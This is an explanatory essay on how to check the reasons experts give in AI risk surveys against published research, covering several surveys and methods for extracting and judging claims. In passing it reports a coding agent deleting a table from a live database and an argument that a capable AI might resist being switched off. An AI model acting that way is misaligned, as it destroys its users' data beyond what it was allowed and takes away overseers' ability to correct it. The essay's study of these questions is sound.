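# Checking the Reasons Experts Give in AI Risk Surveys Against the Evidence

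## What does it mean to check an expert's reasons against the evidence?

The gravest risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have no historical record from which to calculate frequencies, so researchers estimate them partly by asking experts how likely a given harm is within a given period. Increasingly, they also ask for written reasons. An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting expert judgements, usually probabilities. A rationale is the free text in which a respondent gives reasons for a rating or forecast. In a rationale audit, a reader extracts the checkable claims from rationales and compares each with the research available at a stated date.

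For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They used a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 12% chance, on average, of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. One expert gave the kind of reason an auditor has to work with, arguing that "Dangerous capabilities emerge as an emergent property of scaling AI systems", that this "makes them difficult to predict and control", and that even with safety measures "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains".

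This reason mixes four kinds of statement. The first is an observation that dangerous abilities appeared as developers made AI systems larger, which can be checked because it concerns past systems. The second is an assumed causal link, that these abilities are hard to predict and control because they emerge with scale. One can accept the observation and reject the link, for instance by holding that an ability may arrive without warning and still be easy to contain once developers have found it. The third is a forecast that a route to catastrophic misuse will remain despite the safety measures, although "potential" is such a weak word that almost any probability above zero would fit. The fourth is a value judgement, contained in the word "catastrophic". The survey's scale put more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and global democratic collapse on the same level. Saeri and colleagues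 concede that these may not be equivalent, and no research finding could show that they are.

Reassuring rationales can be broken down in the same way. On the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, one participant attributed harm to "human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals". Another replied with an anecdote about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database, presumably as one step in a list of subtasks it had drawn up, and called that pursuing a goal. The two may agree on the facts and differ only over what counts as pursuing a goal.

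### Terms needed to check a claim about scaling

Most AI systems in these surveys are language models or are built around one. A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. In training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and adjust the parameters in small steps to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. They usually then train it further on example answers and on tasks with checkable results.

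The usual measure of prediction error is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/10 adds 2.30. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power that goes into training. To scale a system is to increase some or all of these.

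Loss does not measure which useful tasks a model can do, so researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or competition mathematics. They also choose a metric, the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The choice of metric can change the score considerably. If the right answer to a sum is 8,314 and a model gives 8,315, it scores zero under a metric that requires an exact match, but three quarters under one that counts correct digits. When an expert writes that a capability "emerged", the evidence is normally a benchmark score under a particular metric, and an auditor has to find out which one.

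### Why a probability alone is not enough

When an expert gives only a figure, such as 10%, readers have no claim to look up and can't tell what the expert believes. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues published two comments on the loss of human agency that both give a figure of 10%. One expert assigned it to catastrophic harm, citing gradual disempowerment and the locking-in of values. The other assigned it to severe harm, one level down, citing suicides linked to dependence on AI companions. These reasons need to be checked against different research.

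Even when two experts rate exactly the same outcome, they can reach the same probability for different reasons. In an invented case, catastrophe requires some dangerous capability. The first expert gives the capability a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it does. The second gives the capability a 12.5% chance but puts catastrophe at 80% if it arrives. Both report a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the capability then arrives, the first should move to 20% and the second to 80%. Readers could have foreseen this difference only by knowing the experts' reasons.

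The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the questions whose answers would most inform each group were largely different, which we couldn't learn by comparing the groups' probabilities. The worried group's questions concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

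Even the word used to describe a harm can make a probability misleading. One Delphi participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would reach the survey's threshold for catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, and the participant thought this was entirely possible in a flourishing future. But a reader who saw only a high probability of "catastrophic" harm from unemployment would think the expert who gave it was a pessimist.

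Waiting to see whether experts' forecasts come true is not much help. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. Even when one does resolve, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecaster's probability was right, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Testing a forecaster's probabilities takes many resolved questions, and nobody will have that many about AI catastrophes.

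### Four questions for an audit

An auditor with a claim in hand can ask four things about it:

- Truth: was the claim correct?
- Currency: was it up to date when the expert wrote it?
- Support: would it, if correct, justify the number?
- Reliance: did the expert's number actually depend on it?

Published research can establish whether many observations are true. It can do the same for some causal claims, where someone has varied the supposed cause and measured the effect. Each claim in an audit receives a verdict of supported, contradicted, contested, outdated or not checkable. Most forecasts are not checkable until the forecast date arrives, and value judgements remain uncheckable. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own results. They regard disagreement over who is vulnerable to a risk as largely empirical, and disagreement over who is responsible for it as largely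 normative, so more data would not end it.

Currency is the easiest of the four to establish, because papers carry dates. One participant in the Delphi study extrapolated from research on time horizons (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) and concluded that by 2030 the most advanced models would reliably finish software tasks of 40 to 80 hours. The fair way to judge that reasoning is against the measurements available in autumn 2025. Measurements published since then are useful for checking whether the claim still holds. If new results overtake a claim a year after an expert makes it, the expert made no mistake, though anyone who repeats the claim afterwards may be making one. If the contrary results had already been out for two years when the expert made the claim, it was out of date from the start.

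Checking whether a reason supports the expert's rating is harder, often because of the survey and not the research. One expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The survey's threshold was $100 billion and its horizon was five years, so the expert had apparently divided $100 billion by five. If the loss figure is right, it justifies near-certainty of catastrophe only if the scale refers to total losses over the five years, not to losses in one year or from one event. Saeri and colleagues report that they raised the threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage annually, which somewhat favours the yearly reading. Another panellist, writing about a different risk, asked whether harm meant the total or only the excess over a world without AI. An auditor needs answers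 to both questions before using research on fraud losses to judge whether the claim supports the rating.

Even with a clear scale, the literature can show that a premise is irrelevant or much too weak, but not that a true premise warrants 12% rather than 8%. Automated methods seem to be even coarser. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score 55,463 pairs of forecasts and rationales from a geopolitical tournament on sixty reasoning patterns, including whether the forecast and rationale align. Alignment had the largest positive weight in their formula for predicting accuracy, but the model found it in nearly every rationale, so the three-point score probably detects little more than plain contradictions between text and number.

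The research literature can't show whether an expert relied on a stated reason to reach a number. People may write down the most presentable reason, or find one after they have chosen the number. Some comments in the Delphi study report a change of mind. One participant changed a rating of the education sector from minimally to highly vulnerable after reading the others' comments. This is better evidence of reliance than an assertion alone, because the rating changed, but a wish to agree with the group would also have changed it. A proper test would be to show respondents that one of their claims is false and then ask for the number again.

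The closest large-scale example is a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other to change its forecasts much. Perhaps the forecasts did not depend on the arguments the groups wrote down, but it is just as possible that each group already knew the other's arguments and thought them poor.

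### Reasons or accuracy

There is a respectable case for ignoring rationales. A forecast is useful if it is accurate, people can be right for bad reasons, and fluent prose impresses readers whether or not its author knows the subject. The evidence for this last point is fairly strong. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters gave higher ratings to one another's longer rationales (ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count), although length had essentially no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Track records also predicted who would forecast well better than the text did. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for a composite score built from the reasoning patterns. A long record of resolved forecasts on similar questions is therefore worth using when one is available.

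The forecasting record does not yet settle much about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The domain experts had been markedly more pessimistic about long-run threats from AI, and equal accuracy on near-term questions does not show which group is more likely to be right about those threats.

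On AI progress itself both groups had erred in the same direction. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each had assigned to the scores that language models went on to reach:

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
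| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Scores like these show how much people underestimated progress, but not whether the error came from their beliefs about the pace of investment, the effect of scale or the difficulty of the tests. They therefore give little guidance on what to correct before the next forecast.

Philip Tetlock helped to build the accuracy tournaments, and he and his co-authors in the 2022 proposal do not want to stop at accuracy. Karger and colleagues criticise "traditionalists" who admit only objective accuracy scores, since that leaves explanations unmeasured, and a forecaster can be wrong about an event while right about what drives it. They propose to score an explanation by what it does to its readers' forecasts. If a reader's probability is p before reading and p + Δ afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the explanation earns the average over readers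 of

(p − y)² − ((p + Δ) − y)².

A reader who moves from 20% to 40% on an event that then happens contributes 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the event does not happen, the reader contributes 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. Explanations are still scored on accuracy, so those that persuade people of falsehoods lose points.

The formula needs y, however, and for the long-run questions y won't be known for decades. The same authors suggest that, for these questions, teams of proven forecasters predict one another's median answers, which gives feedback within days. They acknowledge that two teams may converge because they share a misconception. The exercise itself would not expose that, but comparing the teams' reasons with outside research might, at least where the misconception concerns something researchers have already measured. Finding that a reason is false would remove one ground for believing the forecast,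 though it would not prove the forecast wrong, since a correct forecast can rest on a false premise.

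## What written reasons have AI risk surveys collected?

Five collections of written reasons are large or detailed enough to be worth auditing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that pays people to forecast AI progress and its effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three waves. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers 24 risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what thousands of researchers named as their greatest worry. The other two collections, both from 2022, are the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade one another, and Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers.

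| Collection | Who answered | Subject | Text | What shaped the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, first three waves (2025) | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | AI progress, use in science, adoption | 1.7 million words; summaries and selected quotations in print | Fees, and prizes for accuracy and for rationales |
| MIT-led Delphi study (2025) | 272 experts | Severity, vulnerability and responsibility for 24 risks | Optional comments; 3 to 5 excerpts per risk in print, data open | Experts saw one another's comments; many are co-authors |
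| Researcher survey (2024) | 4,260 AI researchers | Greatest worry about AI | 3,718 short answers; counts and one example per category in print | No payment |
| Persuasion tournament (2022) | 169 specialists and superforecasters | Threats to humanity, including AI | Individual rationales and team summaries | Rewards for accuracy and persuasion |
| Gates interviews (2022) | 97 AI researchers | Risks from advanced AI | Anonymised transcripts | The interviewer put arguments to them |

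### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's organisers wanted to survey the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Each survey had five or six forecasting questions, with space to write a rationale for each forecast.

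Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words in this way, but members of the public wrote more than a million of them. Experts wrote about 460,000 words, or about 5,000 rationales at an average of 92 words each. Only a quarter of the expert rationales were longer than 100 words, and 8% were longer than 200. Rationales this short have room for a claim or two but seldom for the evidence behind them. Superforecasters' rationales were longer, with 47% over 100 words.

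Most of this text is about the pace of AI progress rather than the harm AI might do. The first three waves covered topics such as benchmark scores, driverless taxis, drug discovery and electricity use. The rationales are therefore useful for checking beliefs about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but not for finding out why someone expects a catastrophe.

Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters half that, and members of the public $8. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that maximise their expected reward if they report their true probabilities. The institute also awards prizes for the best rationales in each wave. Human judges and language models score the rationales on criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants can't write to please the judges. Secrecy is sensible in a contest, but it means outsiders can't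 tell whether the prizes favour good evidence or mere thoroughness.

Some kinds of expert were much readier to take part than others. Counting people by the list they came from, 96 of 881 policy researchers joined the panel, but only 57 of 1,640 people from industry. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. (Murphy and colleagues drew this last category widely, and it takes in anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk.)

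To correct for this, they gave more weight to the forecasts of under-represented groups, and the headline results barely changed. That is reassuring about the forecasts but much less so about the rationales, because counting one laboratory employee's forecast twice doesn't add the arguments of colleagues who never answered. If people inside the laboratories have distinctive reasons for confidence or alarm, perhaps from unpublished work, LEAP's text probably contains too few of them.

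An auditor also has to know which question a rationale answers. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone who answers 23% for the rapid scenario is predicting a share of votes, not giving that scenario a 23% chance, but Murphy and colleagues describe the average answer as a 23% chance. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a reader explained an error over this kind of framing. The rationales are ambiguous in the same way, because an argument about what fellow panellists will say in 2030 can easily look like an argument about what AI will do.

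In the fourth wave, forecasters reached similar numbers for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast for the world's capacity in very large data centres by the end of 2030 was 92 gigawatts, and the median superforecaster forecast was 86. Some forecasters attributed the building boom and AI companies' high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. These two groups would interpret a fall in share prices quite differently.

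Most readers, however, see a short post about each wave, and condensing a report can change its emphasis. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the full report on the fifth wave "tells a very different story from the summary". Good Judgment is not neutral, since its business depends on human superforecasters and the question was when AI would beat them. Still, an auditor should work from the full reports.

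### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the part of LEAP that bears most directly on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years:

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
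|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The institute reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk between the two. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Nobody can yet check that expectation for AI, but researchers could compare it with how governments have responded to disasters in other industries.

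The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to roughly 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial. Part of this disagreement is about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If an engineered pandemic kills a billion people and its makers used a chatbot for some of the work, two experts can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to count the deaths as AI-caused.

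Respondents thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

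The easiest reasons to check came from a question about regulation. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and that new powers under the EU's AI Act would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of state action and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as restricting an initial release because both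 models were already out, which fits the argument that governments usually regulate use.

For some questions, the post gives reasons for high forecasts but not for low ones. The median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. People with high forecasts cited deepfakes, automated targeting and the advantage that attackers have over defenders. On democracy, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave at least four of the ten largest economies authoritarian by 2040, up from two. The post relates the higher forecasts to AI's usefulness for surveillance and repression. The post also doesn't report how many people gave each reason.

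### The MIT-led Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues published their results in June 2026. For each risk, they asked experts to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and then assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

Assuming nothing changes, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and the centralisation of power (18.0%). Assuming pragmatic efforts, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%. Those for environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation also stayed above 10%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

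These probabilities are high compared with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave one chance in four that a major harm event, if it comes at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% gives about 15% for any AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, though this is only a rough guide because medians do not strictly multiply. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability than that to a single category of risk, even though its threshold of a million deaths was 20,000 times higher. The panels may have held different views, but the questions also differed. LEAP asked about one event, while some Delphi experts may have added up losses over five years or had damage to democracy in mind. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. Only the written reasons could show which of these explanations mattered most.

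Commenting was optional. The supplement reproduces one screen of the feedback that experts received about the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. That screen shows twelve comments under "Reasoning", although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. Other comments may have appeared under another heading, but most ratings probably came with no explanation. People with strong views or spare time are presumably more likely to comment, so a reason that appears often in the comments may be rare among the experts who gave ratings.

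The comments came from a selected group of experts. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, which produced 163 participants. The others apparently came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. All participants had to show at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. They rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise, which left between 34 and 163 people per risk, and Saeri and colleagues accept that people may be especially worried about what they study. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company so, as with LEAP, the people who build the most advanced systems contributed little of the text.

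The comments are not independent of one another, because experts could read earlier comments between rounds, beneath a summary written by a language model. In one published excerpt, an expert replies to "two other experts' comments", but one of the lines quoted begins "Experts raise fundamental questions", which sounds much more like the summary than like a colleague. It is unclear when people wrote the comments. The paper describes optional rationales from the first round onwards, but the supplement places the written comments in the second and third rounds, after their writers had seen what others thought. If five comments make the same claim, five people may not have arrived at it separately.

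The supplement prints three to five excerpts for each risk. Saeri and colleagues chose them by four criteria:

- representativeness, meaning that several experts had made a similar point;
- distinctness from the other excerpts;
- concreteness, such as a named mechanism, sector or example;
- clarity.

These rules are sensible for showing readers a range of views, but they mean the excerpts can't show how common each reason was. Because the excerpts had to be distinct, a reason given by forty experts gets one excerpt, the same as a reason given by four. Selecting for concreteness and clarity probably makes the panel's reasoning look more specific than it was. The excerpts may also contain more checkable errors than a random sample would, since a vague comment contains little that could be wrong. Many excerpts don't explain a probability, because the pool included comments on who is vulnerable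 and who is responsible.

The website that presents the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, narrows the selection further. It illustrates experts' views on how tractable the worst harms are with five quotations that also appear in the main paper, and all five explain why a risk will persist. The supplement includes people who disagree, some of whom doubt that AI systems can have goals of their own, but the website's summary of severity includes none of them. The study's open data is a better starting point for a proper audit than any of the published selections.

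Even a partial set of comments can help readers avoid misinterpreting a rating. Experts gave low ratings to risks concerning the welfare of AI systems. Their comments showed that some had struggled to apply a scale designed for harm to humans, and that they disagreed about whose harm they were rating. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the topic out of their main figures and warned against taking the low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

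### What worries AI researchers

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues reached many more people but collected much less from each. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, offered no payment, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Alongside many multiple-choice questions, they asked an open one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

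Existential risk came to 3.4%, and O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive in the media and in policy. Few respondents put extinction first, but the rest didn't necessarily dismiss it, because the question allowed only one worry. The figure also depends on how the answers were categorised. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment are separate categories, and adding them to existential risk would give as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories.

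Most of the published examples are a single sentence, and many name a worry without giving a reason for it. An auditor can check hardly anything in "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", for example. A few make claims about the world, such as that current AI is only a description of statistical methods. The collection is most useful for finding out which topics researchers raise unprompted. LEAP and the Delphi study provide little evidence on this because their organisers chose the topics.

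The group is also self-selected. The response rate was 7.6%, and the questions were only in English. Its make-up affects the counts. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), but 81% of respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 6% of respondents would have named bias instead of 4.5%. Respondents who thought human-level general AI was inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% against 1%). The answers were almost two years old when the results appeared in March 2026.

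Several other large surveys are of little use for an audit because they were published mainly as numbers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts that included the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The spread of such forecasts shows how far researchers disagree but not what they disagree about, so O'Donovan and colleagues seem too harsh when they complain that this approach reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty among researchers. In another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Some may have expected training data to run out, and others may have thought the basic design of the systems inadequate, but the percentage isn't evidence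 for either claim. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay that also promotes a forecasting system with visible reasoning, argues that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their forecasts and that the usual incentives waste most of that value.

### Arguments between people

In the persuasion tournament, participants had to defend their reasons to people who disagreed. The 169 forecasters first worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. An auditor can therefore see which objections people raised to a claim and whether anyone answered them, which a single survey comment doesn't show. But each team's summary combines several people's views, so it is hard to match a claim to any one person's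 probability. AI was also only one of several threats they discussed, including nuclear war and pandemics.

Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, went deeper into AI itself in interviews with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented each researcher with arguments for taking the risks seriously, for example that a capable system might resist being switched off because it could not otherwise finish its task, and asked for a response. An interviewer can ask what someone means by a vague word or why they reject a premise, so the transcripts contain chains of reasoning too long for a 92-word rationale. But the researchers were mostly reacting on the spot to arguments they had not chosen, so the transcripts are better evidence of how they answered those arguments than of what had formed their views beforehand.

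Both collections were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an auditor has to check their claims about language models against research from that time.

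## How is free text turned into claims that can be checked?

Social scientists have several methods for making sense of interviews and survey comments, and an auditor can borrow from three of them.

In qualitative content analysis, researchers "code" text by assigning passages to categories, and they usually count the passages in each. O'Donovan and colleagues did roughly this when they sorted 3,718 worries about AI into 51 categories. This shows what people wrote about and how often, but a category such as "misinformation" can't be checked against evidence because it is neither true nor false.

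In thematic analysis, researchers look for patterns of meaning across a set of texts. The psychologists Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, define a theme as a pattern of shared meaning around a central idea, and say that many published "themes" are only topics. "Regulation" would be a topic, while "governments act only after a disaster" could be a theme. A theme looks more like a claim than a topic does, but it is the researcher's account of what a group of people meant. It may not have been said by any single respondent, so an auditor can't treat it as any one person's claim.

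In argument mapping, an analyst sets out a conclusion, the premises offered for it and any premises the writer left unstated. The map shows which statements the conclusion depends on. But maps of thousands of arguments are hard to compare unless the analyst also sorts their contents consistently.

A rationale audit therefore needs something like an argument map for each rationale and a codebook for all of them, which is a written set of rules for assigning passages to categories. Some qualitative researchers would object to using a codebook. Braun and Clarke distinguish three families of thematic analysis. In "coding reliability" approaches, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure how often they agree. "Codebook" approaches keep the structured framework but usually drop the agreement statistics. In the "reflexive" approach, which is Braun and Clarke's own, researchers code without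 a fixed framework, can work alone, and draw on their own backgrounds to interpret the text. Braun and Clarke consider agreement statistics meaningless in this approach because they think meaning depends on context and on the reader.

That position is reasonable if the question is what AI risk means to the people who study it, since two careful readers could give different and equally good answers. An audit, however, ends with a verdict on whether a particular claim is right or wrong. If that verdict depends on the reader, the expert who made the claim has good reason to ignore the verdict.

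### From a comment to a list of claims

Suppose an expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and explains (the example is invented):

> AI agents already find software flaws faster than people can fix them, which is itself a loss of control. Attackers adopt new tools before defenders do, so I expect an attack that kills thousands by 2030. No company should be free to run that risk.

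The auditor first splits each expert's written rationale into single claims, though it isn't obvious how finely to split them. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims but could be split further, down to "California exists". An auditor can sensibly stop when a single body of evidence would settle the whole claim. An auditor who splits one mistaken sentence into three false claims counts three errors instead of one, so an audit should report both how many claims are contradicted and how many rationales contain a contradicted claim.

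Metropolitansky and Larson, who built a claim-extraction tool called Claimify at Microsoft Research, judge extracted claims by three criteria: the claims must be true if the original text is true, together they should cover everything in the text that can be verified, and each should keep the context that matters. In their example, a man defends government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulations, a fact-checker might find him opposing rules on healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. They propose checking a claim with and without the missing context, and treating the omission as a problem if the verdict changes. In a survey, the context includes the question, so a LEAP rationale about how panellists will vote in 2030 needs that question attached.

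Next, the auditor fills in unstated premises. The invented expert goes from attackers' head start to thousands of deaths, which makes sense only if [attackers can reach systems on which many lives depend]. Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018), in *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, reconstructed arguments against mainstream climate science in this way. One argument holds that there is no expert consensus because 31,000 scientists dissent. According to Skeptical Science's piece of the same title, this argument needs the premise that people with science degrees are experts on climate change. Most of these people are not, so the argument fails even if the number is right.

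*How to use critical thinking to spot false climate claims*, an article in The Conversation by one of the three researchers, reports that they found reasoning errors in all 42 of the common contrarian arguments they examined. That may well be correct for those arguments, but an auditor should be wary of a method that finds errors in every argument. Someone supplying a missing premise can make almost any argument look foolish by choosing an implausible premise. A charitable auditor supplies the least demanding premise that makes the step reasonable. An audit can also put inferred premises in brackets, as Claimify does with inferred content, so that nobody later attributes a false one to the expert.

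When a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't show which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The experts' rationales in LEAP averaged 92 words, so discarding whole sentences would lose a lot of their text. It is better to mark only the ambiguous claim as not checkable.

The auditor then sorts the claims into four types:

| Type | Claim in the example | What could settle it |
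|---|---|---|
| Empirical | AI agents find software flaws faster than people fix them | Counts of flaws found and fixed |
| Empirical | Attackers adopt new tools before defenders | Studies of how both groups took up earlier tools |
| Predictive | An attack will kill thousands by 2030 | The outcome, once 2030 has passed |
| Conceptual | Finding flaws faster than people can fix them is a loss of control | An agreed definition of "loss of control" |
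| Evaluative | No company should be free to run that risk | No research finding |

Sorting claims is harder than it looks in the table, because vague claims can sound factual. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two annotators classed "Social media platforms influence democratic processes" as a scientific claim worth checking. But the claim doesn't specify the size or direction of the influence, so hardly any result could contradict it. It would help if the codebook required coders to describe a finding that would count against a claim before they call it empirical.

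### Evidence and verdicts

Before looking anything up, the auditor fixes the evidence date. To judge the expert, the auditor uses the day the expert wrote the claim; to judge whether readers can still rely on the claim, the auditor uses the day of the audit. For example, the US order on foreign access to two Anthropic models came after LEAP's ninth survey closed, so it can't count against the survey's forecasters.

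The auditor also needs a search rule, written in advance, that lists the databases, the search terms, the kinds of study that count and when to stop. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shallow search can lead to wrong verdicts. The paper uses 718 claims in biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as whether an object is a planet orbiting a particular star, and takes their status from expert-run databases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 406 of the biology claims. With one abstract per claim that experts had used as a reference, its verdict matched the database 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search, the match fell to 52.2%. The model too often treated a failure to find support as a refutation.

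Ai and colleagues' own system did better by keeping a running record of facts, each linked to its paper and marked as supporting, refuting or neutral. It used the record to choose the next search. It stopped when a separate judge rated the evidence sufficient, or after four rounds. A human auditor can use the same kind of record and a similar stopping rule.

With the evidence collected, the auditor assigns one of five verdicts:

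| Verdict | Position at the evidence date |
|---|---|
| Supported | Relevant studies agree with the claim, and none of similar quality contradicts it |
| Contradicted | Relevant studies report results that are incompatible with the claim, and none of similar quality supports it |
| Contested | Studies of similar quality point in different directions |
| Outdated | Earlier research supported the claim, but later research has overtaken it |
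| Not checkable | The claim is evaluative, too vague, about the future, dependent on a disputed definition, or not yet studied |

Auditors should never label a claim "contradicted" just because the literature does not address it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which describes an encyclopedia written by one language model and checked by another, enforced this rule automatically. If the checker's verdict was "refuted" but its explanation used a phrase such as "does not mention", a program changed the verdict to "insufficient". The program changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. Auditors should also record why a claim is not checkable, because more research could help settle an unstudied claim but not a value judgement.

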